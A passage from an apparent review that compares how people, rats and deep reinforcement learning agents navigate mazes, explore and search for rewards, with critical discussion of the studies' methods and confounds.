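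People also varied much more in how they used the buttons. The standard deviation of their arrow use was 23 percentage points in open grids and 26 in cluttered ones, while the agents all developed similar strategies. Lan and colleagues attribute this similarity to the agents' identical training environments. They suggest training agents in different kinds of environment to see whether this produces some of the variety seen in people, since the street layout where people grow up affects how well they navigate as adults.

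### Does resembling the agents make people near optimal?

Lan and colleagues trained the agents partly to find out whether the human strategy is a good one. People might click on familiar pictures just because they like familiar things, but the agents had no such preference and still used pictures in the same places. They conclude that the human strategies were roughly optimal for this task, if the agents' policies were close to the best possible and the assumptions built into the agents hold.

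*Goal-directed navigation strategies in humans and deep meta-learning agents*, a preprint from October 2024, states in its abstract that "optimal" navigation in new environments relies on a mix of the two strategies. The published abstract changes "optimal" to "effective". The results support this weaker claim well, since both people and agents did worse when they could not choose between the buttons. Whether people's particular mix is close to the best one depends on several further assumptions.

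The agents were judged near optimal because their performance had stopped improving by the end of training and all 20 copies behaved alike. More training of the same kind would therefore probably not have helped, but there could still be a better policy that this network could not learn from these inputs. If the agents were poor at recognising objects from their numbers, a better navigator might use pictures more often than they did, and people who matched the agents would then be using pictures too little.

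The simulated memory has to resemble human memory, because the value of a landmark depends on how well the navigator remembers its position. The errors came from tests that people took after they had reached the goal and perhaps passed some of the landmarks, so their memories at the start of the trip may have been better or worse. The researchers also ran agents with perfect memory, and their supplementary figures show how these agents used the buttons, but the argument in the main text does not use these results.

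The format of the actions matters too. Arrows and pictures carried the same point penalty, which was the only penalty the agents had to consider. People may also want to save effort, and clicking an arrow is easier than looking through four pictures for a familiar one. They could therefore prefer arrows for their ease rather than for shorter paths, and still use the same mix of arrows and pictures as the agents. The distinction between the buttons also depends on shuffling the pictures. If each picture appeared on the side of the current square where its object was, clicking it would indicate both a direction and an object. In *Navigation task and action space*, the available actions helped determine the kind of spatial representation a deep reinforcement learning agent developed, so agents trained with other buttons might have learned a different strategy.

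Even if all these assumptions hold, people and agents match only in the kind of button they use, so a person can use an arrow at the same point as an agent and still go the wrong way. The researchers also excluded 24 of the 501 people for taking far more steps than average, so the conclusion does not cover the weakest navigators.

People can resemble a meta-trained network without reasoning perfectly. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes such networks that reproduce human biases in reasoning about probability. A network can share people's errors if it learned under similar limits, so "optimal" here can only mean the best that a navigator with those limits could do.

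Lan and colleagues also used an agent to check the landmarks that people chose in the third experiment. They retrained it to handle landmarks at the edge of the grid, then tested it with each person's landmarks. It took about 5 per cent fewer steps with chosen landmarks than with random ones. This supports the idea that people chose useful places, because the agent did not help choose them. But the researchers also gave the agent each person's level of memory error, and people who chose their own landmarks remembered them better. To isolate the effect of position, they would have to use the same memory error for both groups.

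A more direct test of optimality would compare people with many strategies, including some that no agent learned. In a small grid, researchers could write a planning program that tracks every square where the player might be and chooses the move with the lowest expected number of remaining steps. They could then force the program to use more or fewer pictures and measure how many steps this adds. If many different mixes of directions and pictures worked almost equally well, the agreement between people and agents would be weak evidence that people navigate optimally.

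In *The road ahead*, Engstrom and Warren (2026) describe a similar comparison for people walking through mazes. In their simulations, keeping closest to the straight line to the goal produced shorter paths than other strategies that used no knowledge of the maze. Real walkers also tended to keep close to that line, but they avoided turning away from the direction they were already walking or facing. Players in the grid game clicked buttons instead of turning their bodies, so the game could not show whether such a habit would lead people to depart from the agents' strategy.

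## Detours, shortcuts and hidden platforms

If roadworks close a familiar street, a commuter who walks it from habit will go up to the barrier, while one with a mental map can work out another route. Lan and colleagues gave their players a new grid on every trial, so nobody had an old route to give up. Researchers who study animals often let the animal learn a place and then change it.

Researchers have since used three classic tests from animal and human research, involving detours, hidden platforms and shortcuts, to compare living navigators with artificial ones. In the detour study, people and simulated learners navigated the same mazes, but the learners were not deep networks. In the hidden-platform and shortcut studies, researchers trained deep agents and compared them with people tested in other studies.

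### One maze with twenty-five layouts

For *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues built the Tartarus maze, a square floor of 10 by 10 tiles. The goal was an unmarked tile that never moved, and the only landmark was a black curtain along one side. The researchers could remove tiles to create impassable gaps.

Nine rats ran on a real floor two metres wide, while eighteen people sat on a swivel chair and moved through a virtual copy using a headset. In the simulation, people's size and speed matched a rat's, and fog hid every tile except the neighbouring ones. After a five-second wait at the goal, rats received chocolate milk and people received a cash bonus. Because rats cannot be given instructions, the researchers told people only that the maze contained a hidden reward and that they should earn as much as possible, quickly and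 efficiently.

Both groups first practised on the complete floor until they could usually reach the goal within 45 seconds. This took people 41 minutes on average and rats 24 sessions. They then had ten trials on each of 25 layouts with missing tiles, in the same order. The starting tile changed on every trial, and later starts required longer and more winding routes.

People reached the goal more often than rats and took more efficient routes, although rats did better on three of the layouts. The two species still spent their time in similar parts of the maze, with a correlation of 0.67 between their maps of time spent on each tile.

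### Habits, plans and predictions

The researchers ran three simulated learners through the same layouts. Each learner received its exact tile as input rather than an image, and stored what it learned in a table or grid with separate entries for each tile. A deep agent would instead use the shared weights of a neural network. The results are therefore not direct evidence about deep agents, but the three learners are useful reference points because how they work is fully known.

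- The *model-free* learner stores a value for each move from each tile, which estimates how much reward will follow. It chooses the move with the highest value. This resembles a habit, because the learner has no record of which tiles lead where.
- The *model-based* learner, or planner, keeps a map of present and missing tiles. It corrects the map whenever it stands next to a change, and it works out the shortest route to the goal before each move.
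- The *successor representation* lies between the two. For every pair of tiles, it stores how often a navigator who starts on one can expect to visit the other, with later visits counting for less.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that a blocked route changes only a small part of a map. But it changes the stored value of every place whose usual route ran through the blockage, so a model-free learner has much more to relearn than one that uses a map.

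The successor representation is a table, M:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

T holds the probability that the next move from one tile leads to another, T² does the same for two moves ahead, and so on. I counts the tile where the navigator already stands. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later visits. The value of a tile s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward on tile s′ and the sum runs over all tiles.

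Suppose there are three tiles in a row, A, B and C. The navigator always walks from A to B to C, where the trip ends, and γ is 0.9. The table M is:

| Starting tile | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a reward of 1 on C, the values of the three tiles are the numbers in the last column (0.81, 0.9 and 1). If the reward moves to B, the values become those in the middle column (0.9, 1 and 0) as soon as the navigator knows where the reward is. A model-free learner would have to discover the new values by trial and error.

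A gap in the floor is harder for the successor learner. If one opens between B and C, the planner marks it and immediately stops planning routes across it. The successor learner still has an entry of 0.9 for getting from B to C. When it has to step back from B to A, it moves that entry part of the way towards 0.73, which is the entry for getting from A to C (0.81) multiplied by the discount of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for B falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The learner may therefore walk into a dead end several times, although the one in the study adjusted faster because it also passed part of each correction back to the tiles it had just crossed. In the simulations, the successor learner at first made mistakes like those of the model-free learner, but began to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

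### Which learner moves like people and rats?

De Cothi and colleagues compared the learners with people and rats in two ways. They began by moving each learner along the path that a person or rat had actually taken. At every tile, they converted the learner's values for the open neighbouring tiles into probabilities:

probability of moving to tile i = e^V(i) / Σ e^V(j)

If two neighbouring tiles are open and have values of 0.9 and 0.6, the learner moves to them with probabilities of 57 and 43 per cent. The *likelihood* of a person's path under that learner is the product of the probabilities of all the person's moves. For each person, the researchers chose the learning rate and discount that gave each learner its best result.

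The successor learner gave the highest likelihood on 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. The model-free learner did worst overall in both species. For people, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the successor learner and the planner was 538. This is overwhelming as a total, but it is summed over 4,500 trials (18 people with 250 trials each). On an average trial, the successor learner gave the person's path a probability only about 13 per cent higher than the planner did. Its advantage over the model-free learner was larger, at about 53 per cent.

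A learner can predict someone's next move fairly well and still take a different route when it chooses its own moves, so the researchers also had the learners navigate on their own. For each individual and each layout, they trained a learner on that individual's paths through all the earlier layouts, then ran it 100 times on the new one. The share of moves the learners made at random fell from 10 per cent on the first trial to 1 per cent on the tenth.

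The planner was the closest match to people by success rate. It reached the goal more often than they did on the first five trials of a layout and about as often on the last five. The model-free learner got worse from trial to trial as the starts became harder. The researchers also measured the directness and direction of each path, and how far a walker would have to go from each point on the real path to reach the simulated one. On both measures, the successor learner was closest to people and to rats overall, but people's paths were closer to the planner's during the first five trials on a new layout.

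De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes effort, so a navigator may rely on stored experience instead once that works well enough. However, the later trials on each layout also had harder starting positions. People may have stopped resembling the planner because they had learned the layout or because long detours are difficult to plan. Giving some people the starting positions in reverse order would help separate these explanations.

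The planner also had unrealistically good information: its memory kept every gap, and it always had its exact tile, while people had to judge their position in fog from a single curtain. Someone who plans with an incomplete map, or who is two tiles away from where they think they are, will also walk into dead ends. The study did not compare the successor learner with a planner that had imperfect memory.

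The fixed goal creates another difficulty. When all the reward is on one tile, only that tile's column in the table affects the learner's choices. In the example with the goal on C, the values were the last column, and the correction after the gap used only numbers from that column. A learner that stored one value for each tile, and made no predictions about any place except the goal, would have the same values and make the same moves.

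The successor learner's better fit must therefore come from other differences between it and the model-free learner. It attaches values to tiles instead of moves, so what it learns about a tile immediately affects the choice from every neighbouring tile. It also learns from the moves the navigator actually made, while the model-free learner assumes the best-looking move will come next. The results are good evidence against both pure model-free habit and perfect planning, but much weaker evidence that people carry a predictive map of the whole maze. Moving the goal would test for such a map, because a navigator with the full table could revalue every tile at once.

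### Deep agents in a water maze

In the Morris water maze, a rat or mouse swims in a pool of cloudy water that hides a platform just below the surface. Over many trials, the animal has to learn where the platform is from the surroundings. Researchers have made virtual versions for people.

Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained deep agents in a simplified two-dimensional version of the maze. The pool was a square 300 units wide, with the platform always near the south-east corner. The agent had a small recurrent network and learned by PPO over three million steps. It sensed the distance and colour of the walls along twelve sight lines, which covered about 57 degrees in front of it. At each step it could either move forward, turn or wait. Each trip began at a random place and ended when the agent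 reached the platform, which earned a reward of 1, or after 200 steps.

Liu and Borisyuk made seven versions with different landmarks and trained ten agents in each. In the easiest, the four walls had different colours. In several harder ones, the only landmark was a small poster on one wall. In another, all the walls looked the same.

To identify the agents' strategies, the researchers drew each trip as a picture and trained an image-recognition network to sort the pictures into five classes. They had labelled 100 to 200 examples of each class by hand.

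- *Stuck*: the agent hardly leaves its starting place.
- *Circling*: it goes round the pool at a steady distance from the walls until it runs into the platform.
- *Corner test*: it heads for a corner, typically the one it happens to be facing, and then corrects its course.
- *Indirect*: it reaches the platform after a few detours.
- *Direct*: it goes more or less straight there.

Liu and Borisyuk call the first two classes non-spatial and the last three spatial, because they think the last three involve knowing where things are. The image network classified paths correctly about 80 per cent of the time across the five classes, and over 90 per cent of the time when the choice was only between spatial and non-spatial.

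They then tested copies of each agent saved at eight points in training, using the same 100 starting positions. With four wall colours, almost all agents eventually travelled directly to the platform. With a poster on the north wall, untrained agents were often stuck, and circling was common early in training. Direct trips and corner tests later replaced much of the circling, but some agents still circled at the end of training. Circling is slow but reaches the platform, so an agent that discovers it early can come to depend on it.

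An additional training task reduced this dependence. Some agents had to predict at every step which wall they were facing, and the program corrected their answers. They learned more slowly at first, and more of them got stuck early on, but they finished with better policies and hardly circled at all.

The classes describe the shape of a path, but paths with different shapes can come from the same strategy. When all the walls look alike, an agent cannot tell which corner it is in, so its best strategy is to try the corners one after another. The image network labelled about 25 per cent of these trips direct, 25 per cent corner tests and 50 per cent circling, depending on how many corners the agent had to try. Half of the trips therefore counted as spatial because of lucky guesses.

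### Setting the agents beside mice and people

Liu and Borisyuk compared their agents with published results from mice in a real pool and people in a virtual one. The human results came from *Variants of the Morris water maze task* (Schoenfeld, Schiffelholz and colleagues, 2017). Liu and Borisyuk used the first and second-to-last trials for mice and people, and tested agents after 80,000 and 1.6 million training steps.

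Liu and Borisyuk could compare only the shares of spatial and non-spatial search, because the finer classes for mice and agents do not correspond. The mouse classes included "scanning" and "focal search", which the agents' list lacked, and nobody had sorted the mouse paths into corner tests. The sorting methods also differed. *Adult-Generated Hippocampal Neurons Allow the Flexible Use of Spatially Precise Learning Strategies*, the source of the mouse scheme, describes a program that applied rules in a fixed order, based on measurements such as the time a mouse spent in each zone of the pool. People then classified the paths that fitted no rule. Liu and Borisyuk sorted the agents' paths with an image network, which mostly confused one spatial class with another, so its division into spatial and non-spatial search was also its most reliable output.

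Mice, people and agents all used more spatial search late in training than early. This is a real similarity, but almost any navigator that gets better at finding a hidden platform would show the same change.

Even the two-way split between spatial and non-spatial strategies was not applied consistently across groups. A mouse that swims round at the platform's distance from the wall is "chaining", which is counted as spatial in the comparison. Liu and Borisyuk describe the agents' circling as the same behaviour but count it as non-spatial.

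The resemblance is also partly due to the choice of agents. Those in the comparison had trained with the wall-facing task and rarely circled, whereas agents without such a task kept circling, which mice and people seldom do. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the difference comes from motivation, since an agent is rewarded only for reaching the platform and will keep any method that works, while a mouse may want to escape the water as fast as possible.

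The stages of learning do not match either. The "early" agents had trained for 80,000 steps, which is at least 400 trips, since a trip lasts at most 200 steps. They had therefore practised far more than a mouse in its first trial, and more than many mice ever do. In the experiment recorded in *Water maze tracking data* (Overall and Kempermann, 2019), for example, mice had six trials a day for three days.

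### A shortcut that is sometimes open

Agents that have learned a reliable route may ignore a better one when it appears. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this depends on past experience. Their new maze had a corridor along the top, with a hidden goal at its right-hand end. Agents could always enter the corridor the long way round, and on some trips they could also take a shortcut through a gap in the middle of its long wall. When the shortcut was closed, the gap was filled by a pink panel, the only coloured object in the maze.

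The researchers varied the probability, p, that the shortcut was open on any training trip, from 0.1 for some agents to 0.8 for others. They trained every agent for six million steps, counted from when it first began to reach the goal. At 36 points during this training, they tested a frozen copy of each agent on 50 trips with the shortcut open and 50 with it closed.

All the agents quickly learned an efficient route for trips with the shortcut closed. When it was open, agents with p = 0.1 used it about half the time by the end of training, and agents with p of 0.3 or more used it nearly every time.

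This is a difference in how fast the agents learned, and it may not be a lasting preference. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with p = 0.1 had met roughly a third as many open shortcuts as those with p = 0.3. Liu and Borisyuk think all the agents might come to use the shortcut consistently with longer training. Comparing the agents after equal numbers of trips with the shortcut open would show whether rarity has any effect beyond reducing practice.

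### Padua and Salt Lake City

The idea for the shortcut maze came from research on people. Barhorst-Cates, Meneghetti and colleagues tested 56 students in Padua, Italy, and 56 in Salt Lake City, Utah, for *Effects of home environment structure on navigation preference and performance* (2021). Salt Lake City has a regular grid of streets named by compass direction, and mountains are visible from almost everywhere. Padua has winding streets between tall buildings and no mountains to navigate by.

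In one test, the Dual Solutions Paradigm, students watched a one-minute video of a route through a virtual maze three times and then had to find objects along it, with 39 seconds for each. They could follow the route or take shortcuts through parts of the maze the video had not shown. On successful trips where a shortcut was available, students in Padua took it 57 per cent of the time and students in Salt Lake City 45 per cent (p = 0.02). The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people from grid cities like Salt Lake City tend to describe space in map-like terms, which should make shortcuts easier to find. They now suggest that irregular streets like Padua's give people harder and therefore more useful practice.

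Liu and Borisyuk compare their agents with p = 0.1 to people from Salt Lake City and those with p = 0.8 to people from Padua. Among both agents and people, the group from the environment with more shortcuts took more of them.

The human evidence for this analogy is weak. The Dual Solutions test had two mazes, but a technical error meant that all the students in Salt Lake City did the same one. In Padua, 21 students did that maze and 34 did the other. The difference between the cities may therefore be partly due to the mazes. It was also smaller under a looser definition of a successful trip, at 51 against 43 per cent (p = 0.06). Only 29 of the 56 students in Utah said they came from the Salt Lake valley. The two groups also differed in language and in local customs for giving directions.

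In this test, the more a student favoured shortcuts, the fewer objects they found. This is clear from the regression in the article's results, although its discussion states the reverse. On average, neither group found even half of the objects, perhaps because many students had forgotten parts of the route.

The agents and the students also had different tasks. The agents were tested in the maze where they had trained, and the shortcut was a gap they had met many times, whereas the students had to work out a path they had never seen in an unfamiliar maze. If growing up in Padua helped the students, they must have carried something over from the city to the maze, which the agents never had to do. To model this, researchers could meta-train agents on street plans with either few or many shortcuts and then test them all in a new maze.

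Finally, the pink panel disappeared whenever the shortcut opened, so agents with few shortcuts also saw this landmark more often. This matches the contrast between the two cities, since Salt Lake City has both fewer shortcuts and steadier landmarks, but it makes it impossible to separate the effects of shortcuts from those of landmarks.

### Predictions that await human participants

Liu and Borisyuk did not test people in either study. They measured what their agents did and derived four predictions about people from it.

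- In a square water maze with poor landmarks, people will start to test corners. Agents did this often when they had only a small poster and almost never with four wall colours.
- People will learn to navigate better if an experimenter asks them simple questions during practice, such as which compass direction they are closest to facing, and then gives the answer. Agents that had to answer questions of this kind finished with better policies.
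- A few demonstrations of shortcuts before the Dual Solutions test will greatly increase the number that people take, and further demonstrations will add less. This rests on the large difference between agents with p = 0.1 and p = 0.3.
- Among inexperienced navigators, those from places with steady landmarks will know landmarks better. Among experienced ones, those from irregular places will. The evidence for this comes from changes inside the agents' networks during training.

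The question-and-answer prediction is the easiest to test fairly, because researchers can assign people to practise with or without the questions but cannot choose who grows up in Padua.

### What a shared maze makes possible

In the Tartarus study, people, rats and the three learners all faced the same layouts from the same starting tiles, so the difficulty of the maze cannot explain why one learner resembled people more than another. The comparison can rule out a particular learner, but the best of the three may still be a wrong account of how people navigate. Researchers could apply the same method to deep agents by sending a trained network through the 25 layouts and calculating which of the three learners assigns the highest probability to the network's moves.

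Liu and Borisyuk controlled which landmarks and shortcuts their agents met, so it is reasonable to conclude that these caused the differences between groups of agents. They had no such control over the people, who took part in another experiment. If agents circle more than people do, the cause may be the learning method, but it may also be the square pool, the separate actions for turning and walking, the amount of practice or how the paths were sorted.

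Similar numbers from separate experiments can be just as misleading. Agents with p = 0.1 took the shortcut about 50 per cent of the time, and students in Salt Lake City took shortcuts 45 per cent of the time. But the agents' figure covers every test trip with the shortcut open, while the students' figure leaves out the trips on which they failed to find the object, which made up more than half of their trips.

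For a direct comparison in the water maze, researchers would need to test people in the same square pool as the agents, with the same posters and the same rule against turning while moving, and classify both sets of paths with one program. This could also show whether people test corners, which cannot be studied in the usual round pool because it has no corners.

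## Exploring and searching for rewards

In the detour and shortcut studies, navigators had practised reaching the goal before the researchers changed the route. Navigators who do not know the goal's location have to search for it, and those who can see several rewards have to decide which to collect first. Both have to balance *exploring* to gain new information against *exploiting* what they already know.

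People and deep agents often explore at different times. A child in a new maze explores it for a few minutes, whereas an agent explores mainly during training, over millions of steps, by acting partly at random or by earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Once trained, the agent may go straight to the reward and explore very little. A comparison therefore has to specify whether the agent is still learning or has finished training.

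### Young children in a maze

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) had four- and five-year-olds explore mazes in DeepMind Lab, using a controller with the four actions an agent would have. The children first explored for three minutes without a goal, then searched for a "gummy" in a maze with the same layout. In a third round, they searched again with the most direct route blocked. The researchers divided the children into three groups by how much of the maze they had covered in the first round.

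| Group | Share of the maze explored without a goal | Average steps to the gummy |
|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | 71% | 66 |

Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the high explorers had built a more complete mental model of the maze and used it to find the gummy. But a child who handles the controller well would also cover more ground and waste fewer steps. The third round offers little support for the mental model explanation. A mental model should be especially useful when the direct route is closed, yet the researchers found no link in that round between how much children had explored and how many steps they took. Kosoy, Pathak and colleagues had suggested such a link in their earlier pilot, *Curiouser and Curiouser* (2019). The 2020 results are also preliminary, since the researchers were still collecting data.

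### Depth-first search

The researchers tested how systematically the children searched by comparing their moves with *depth-first search*. In this method, the searcher follows a path to a dead end, then returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch and takes that branch.

Suppose a maze has two junctions, A and B. The start leads to A. The left branch at A is a dead end that holds the gummy, and the right branch leads to B. B leads to two more dead ends, one to the north and one to the south.

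1. The searcher reaches A and happens to go right. The rule allows either branch.
2. At B, the searcher goes north and reaches a dead end.
3. The searcher returns to B, which still has an untried branch, and goes south to another dead end.
4. B has no untried branches left, so the searcher returns to A, goes left and finds the gummy.

A child who came back from the northern dead end and walked through B to A without trying the southern branch would break the rule, but would find the gummy sooner in this maze.

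Kosoy and colleagues compared children's moves with depth-first search only at junctions and dead ends, because anyone who keeps walking down a corridor is following that strategy. The moves matched 89.61 per cent of the time in free exploration and 96.04 per cent when the children had a goal (p = 0.0073). The researchers conclude that children searched more systematically with a goal.

Both percentages are less impressive than they look, because much of the agreement is automatic. At a dead end, the only possible move is to turn back. At a new junction of three corridors, both unexplored corridors agree with the rule, so a child choosing at random among all three would agree two times in three. The round with the goal also came second, in a layout the children had already seen. A child who walks directly to the gummy never revisits a cell, so the path agrees perfectly with depth-first search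 whether the child searched systematically, remembered the layout or got lucky. Sending a random walker through the same mazes would give a baseline, and having some children start with the goal round would show how much familiarity matters.

### A prediction about deep agents

Kosoy and colleagues predicted that most deep reinforcement learning agents would not show the children's depth-first pattern in these mazes, but they did not test this. They reasoned that an agent with a novelty bonus usually has to find an interesting area by chance before the bonus can draw it back there, whereas a child can head for an opening because it is unexplored.

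In one experiment, some children followed a trail of apples to the goal and others explored without one. All the children later had to find the goal without apples, and then with the main route blocked. The researchers similarly expected that some agents trained with the apples would never find the goal once the route was blocked. Early data suggested that the children who had followed the apples explored less but did no worse in the blocked maze.

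In a later conference abstract, Kosoy and colleagues report comparing the moves of 60 children aged four to six, turn by turn, with depth-first search and with an agent driven by the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, a curiosity reward like the one Dubey and colleagues gave their agent. They say the study shows where and when children differ from both, but the abstract gives no figures. In an article for a wider audience, Kosoy, Collins and Chan (2020) still listed a comparison with reinforcement learning agents as a next step. The group did complete such a comparison of exploration in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, but the task was to work out causes and effects rather than to find a way through a maze.

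Evidence suggests that the prediction should not cover every kind of deep agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that their recurrent foraging agents developed structured exploration and a form of implicit planning, much like foraging insects and rodents. An agent with memory can learn how to search during training and keep using that method afterwards. Nobody has shown that such an agent would follow depth-first search in the children's mazes, but researchers could score its moves by the same rule.

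### Adults, children and agents in an open-ended game

An overlapping group of researchers did compare people with deep agents in *Crafter*, a simple two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The player explores a world of trees, water, stone and enemies, gathering materials and making tools. The character has to eat, drink and sleep to survive, and when it dies, a new world begins. The game records *achievements* such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and some of them depend on others.

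Du and colleagues first presented the comparison in *What Can AI Learn from Human Exploration?* (2023). Lidayan, Du and colleagues presented a fuller version in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025). They analysed 26 children, averaging nine years old, and 24 adults. The players watched a video about the controls, then played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score.

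The researchers trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, with 13 seeds per kind. One received a reward for reaching the boundary between familiar and new situations, and another for visiting varied situations. The third received a reward for staying healthy and unlocking achievements, so its reward indicated what mattered in the game. A fourth kind acted at random.

Adults scored higher than both novelty-seeking agents on all five measures of exploration, which included the share of the map visited and the number and difficulty of achievements unlocked. They also scored higher than the children on every measure except breadth, which measures how thoroughly a player completes the easier achievements before the harder ones. The agent rewarded for achievements did about as well as adults on the average number of achievements per life, which is close to what it was rewarded for.

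Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. People took about five steps a second, so a million steps would be about 56 hours of play. But 77 per cent of the children and 54 per cent of the adults had already played *Minecraft*, while the agents began with no knowledge of trees or pickaxes. The gap therefore reflects differences in prior knowledge as well as in exploration. Dubey and colleagues had found with their disguised games that prior knowledge was very useful to people.

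The sampling of the agents' play also matters. Lidayan and colleagues took 25 episodes from each agent, spread evenly over its training, to roughly match the 5 to 28 episodes that people played. Agents took many random actions during the first quarter of training, so some of these episodes show little of what the agents eventually learned. The sample would also exclude any achievement an agent reached only in other episodes.

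### What were the players trying to maximise?

Lidayan and colleagues then asked whether successful explorers do well on three quantities that researchers often use as rewards for curiosity.

- *Entropy* measures how varied a player's situations are: H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in situation s. With logarithms to base 2, a player who divides the time equally among four situations has an entropy of 2 bits. One who spends 97 per cent of the time in one situation and 1 per cent in each of the others has about 0.24 bits.
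- *Information gain* measures how new the player's experiences are. The total for trying an action in a situation N times is log(1 + N), so repeats add less and less. With natural logarithms, the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10.
- *Empowerment* measures control, as the largest amount of information that a choice of action can carry about what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If the result is random whatever the player does, empowerment is zero, even though the results vary.

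People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, perhaps because a player can raise it by trying every button everywhere, even where most buttons do nothing. The 2023 abstract reported that the quantities were consistently related to success in both people and novelty-seeking agents. Entropy rose quickly early in play and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest rewarding agents for variety at first and for control later.

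These correlations do not show that people were trying to maximise entropy or empowerment. The researchers defined a situation by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. A player who makes a pickaxe unlocks an achievement and enters a new situation at the same time, which ties achievements to entropy by definition. Total empowerment is a sum over situations, estimated from what the player has already tried, so it tends to grow the longer someone plays. Many children stopped early, which would lower their achievements and empowerment.

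The three quantities also reveal little about navigation, because the researchers left out the player's position and excluded ordinary movements. Only the share of the map visited measures spatial exploration directly. The quantities did not work as expected as rewards either, since the agent rewarded for entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents. Its reward measured variety in the network's own representation of the game, which evidently differed from variety in the situations the researchers counted.

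Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements per life (ρ = 0.8). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and children who were doing well may have had more goals to mention.

### A near reward or a larger one

A navigator who can see the rewards must still weigh their value against their distance. Beausoleil, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *The Nature of Decision-Making*, compared six people with a deep agent on a grid of 27 by 27 squares. One kind of target was worth 5 points and the other 15. The agent learned by *deep Q-learning*, in which a network estimates the future reward for each possible move, and trained on 50 million frames of random layouts. People completed 156 trials in four conditions.

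When there were only enough moves to reach one target, both people and the agent preferred the larger reward. When there was time to collect both, Beausoleil and colleagues found that people had no preference about which to take first if the smaller reward was about 4.5 moves closer. For the agent, the difference was about 3 moves, so it would go to the smaller reward first for a smaller saving in distance than people would.

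The agent's figure may reflect how heavily the researchers chose to discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per move, 15 points ten moves away are worth 5.2, but with a discount of 0.99 they are worth 13.6. A different discount could therefore make the agent more or less like people. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that in a related task, foraging among separate patches of food, agents came close to the best possible behaviour once the researchers allowed for discounting.

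In another condition, players had either 15 or 25 moves. People usually took the limit into account after at least one trial, but the agent behaved as if the two limits were the same. The researchers conclude that the agent does not understand, as people do, how the number of moves affects long-term reward. But as they describe it, the network received only the picture of the grid. Unless that picture showed how many moves remained, training could not have taught the agent to plan differently for 15 moves than for 25. A fair test would add the number of remaining moves to its input.

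The last condition presented the same layout four times, rotated to a different orientation each time. The agent changed its path although the problem was the same, which suggests that it had not learned to treat rotated layouts as equivalent. If it was still taking occasional random actions, as it did in training, these would explain some of the changes. Its paths still varied less than people's, as did the routes of the agents in the obstacle field. The study tested six people and one agent, which is enough to show that such differences occur but too few to show how common they are.

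Language models, which choose their actions by processing text, also tend to repeat solutions. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested them on text games with unfamiliar rules. In games that stayed the same between attempts, successive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.66 for the models and 0.54 for people. The human figure covers only the three best players of each game, so it may not describe people in general.

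### Learning to search from human movement

Agents can also start from human exploration rather than from scratch. In *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to accomplish human-level performance*, Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues (2022) recorded five people collecting coins in an open virtual field 160 metres wide. Of the 325 coins, 225 lay in four clusters and the rest were scattered. Coins were visible only within eight metres. Each person had ten eight-minute runs on each of two consecutive days, and the researchers used the 50 runs from the second day. People collected an average of 244 coins, or 75 per cent.

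The researchers first trained a separate network to imitate each run. They adjusted its weights to maximise the likelihood of the person's moves, the measure that De Cothi and colleagues used to compare their learners. The network received its position, whether a coin was within eight metres, and the direction of the nearest visible coin.

Imitation alone did not match human scores. One likely reason is that the network had no memory. A person may go north from a certain spot on the first visit, collect the northern cluster of coins, and go south on the next visit. If no coin is in view, the network cannot distinguish the two visits.

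The researchers then trained each network further with PPO for ten million steps, equivalent to about 2,900 eight-minute runs. Of the 50 resulting policies, 39 beat the human average and 31 beat the run they had imitated. PPO without imitation fell well short in the same number of steps, though Giammarino and colleagues point out that it might reach human level with much more training. The human runs therefore sped up the agents' learning, but the experiment does not show that human guidance is necessary.

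| Share of coins collected | Human runs that achieved it | Policies that achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | 80% | 88% |
| More than 80% | 22% | 38% |
| More than 85% | 10% | 0% |

The policies did better on average, but none matched the best human runs. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because each policy's score is an average over eight seeds with ten trials each, which evens out lucky and unlucky trials, whereas each human score comes from one run. The scores also compare only coins, not paths, so a policy that began by imitating a person may have ended up searching quite differently.

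To see how well the agents adapted, the researchers moved the coins and trained the networks for two million more steps. Of the policies that had already trained with PPO, 92 per cent then collected more than 80 per cent of the coins, compared with 18 per cent of those that had only imitated people. However, the PPO group had by then received 12 million steps of reinforcement learning, and the imitation group only two million. The new layout also had all its coins in clusters, which may have made them easier to collect, and the researchers did not test people on it.

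Giammarino and colleagues attribute the adaptation to the signals about nearby coins, which remain useful wherever the coins are. In support, they trained new agents that received only their position, and after imitation and PPO these did worse in all 50 comparisons than agents with all the inputs. Agents that received only the coin signals also did worse, since they could not organise a search without memory or position. The successful agents needed both kinds of information, but what they learned about where to look applied to only one field. When the coins moved, they needed further training to learn the new places, while a person could begin to remember them during the first run.

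## Asking people whether an agent moves like a human

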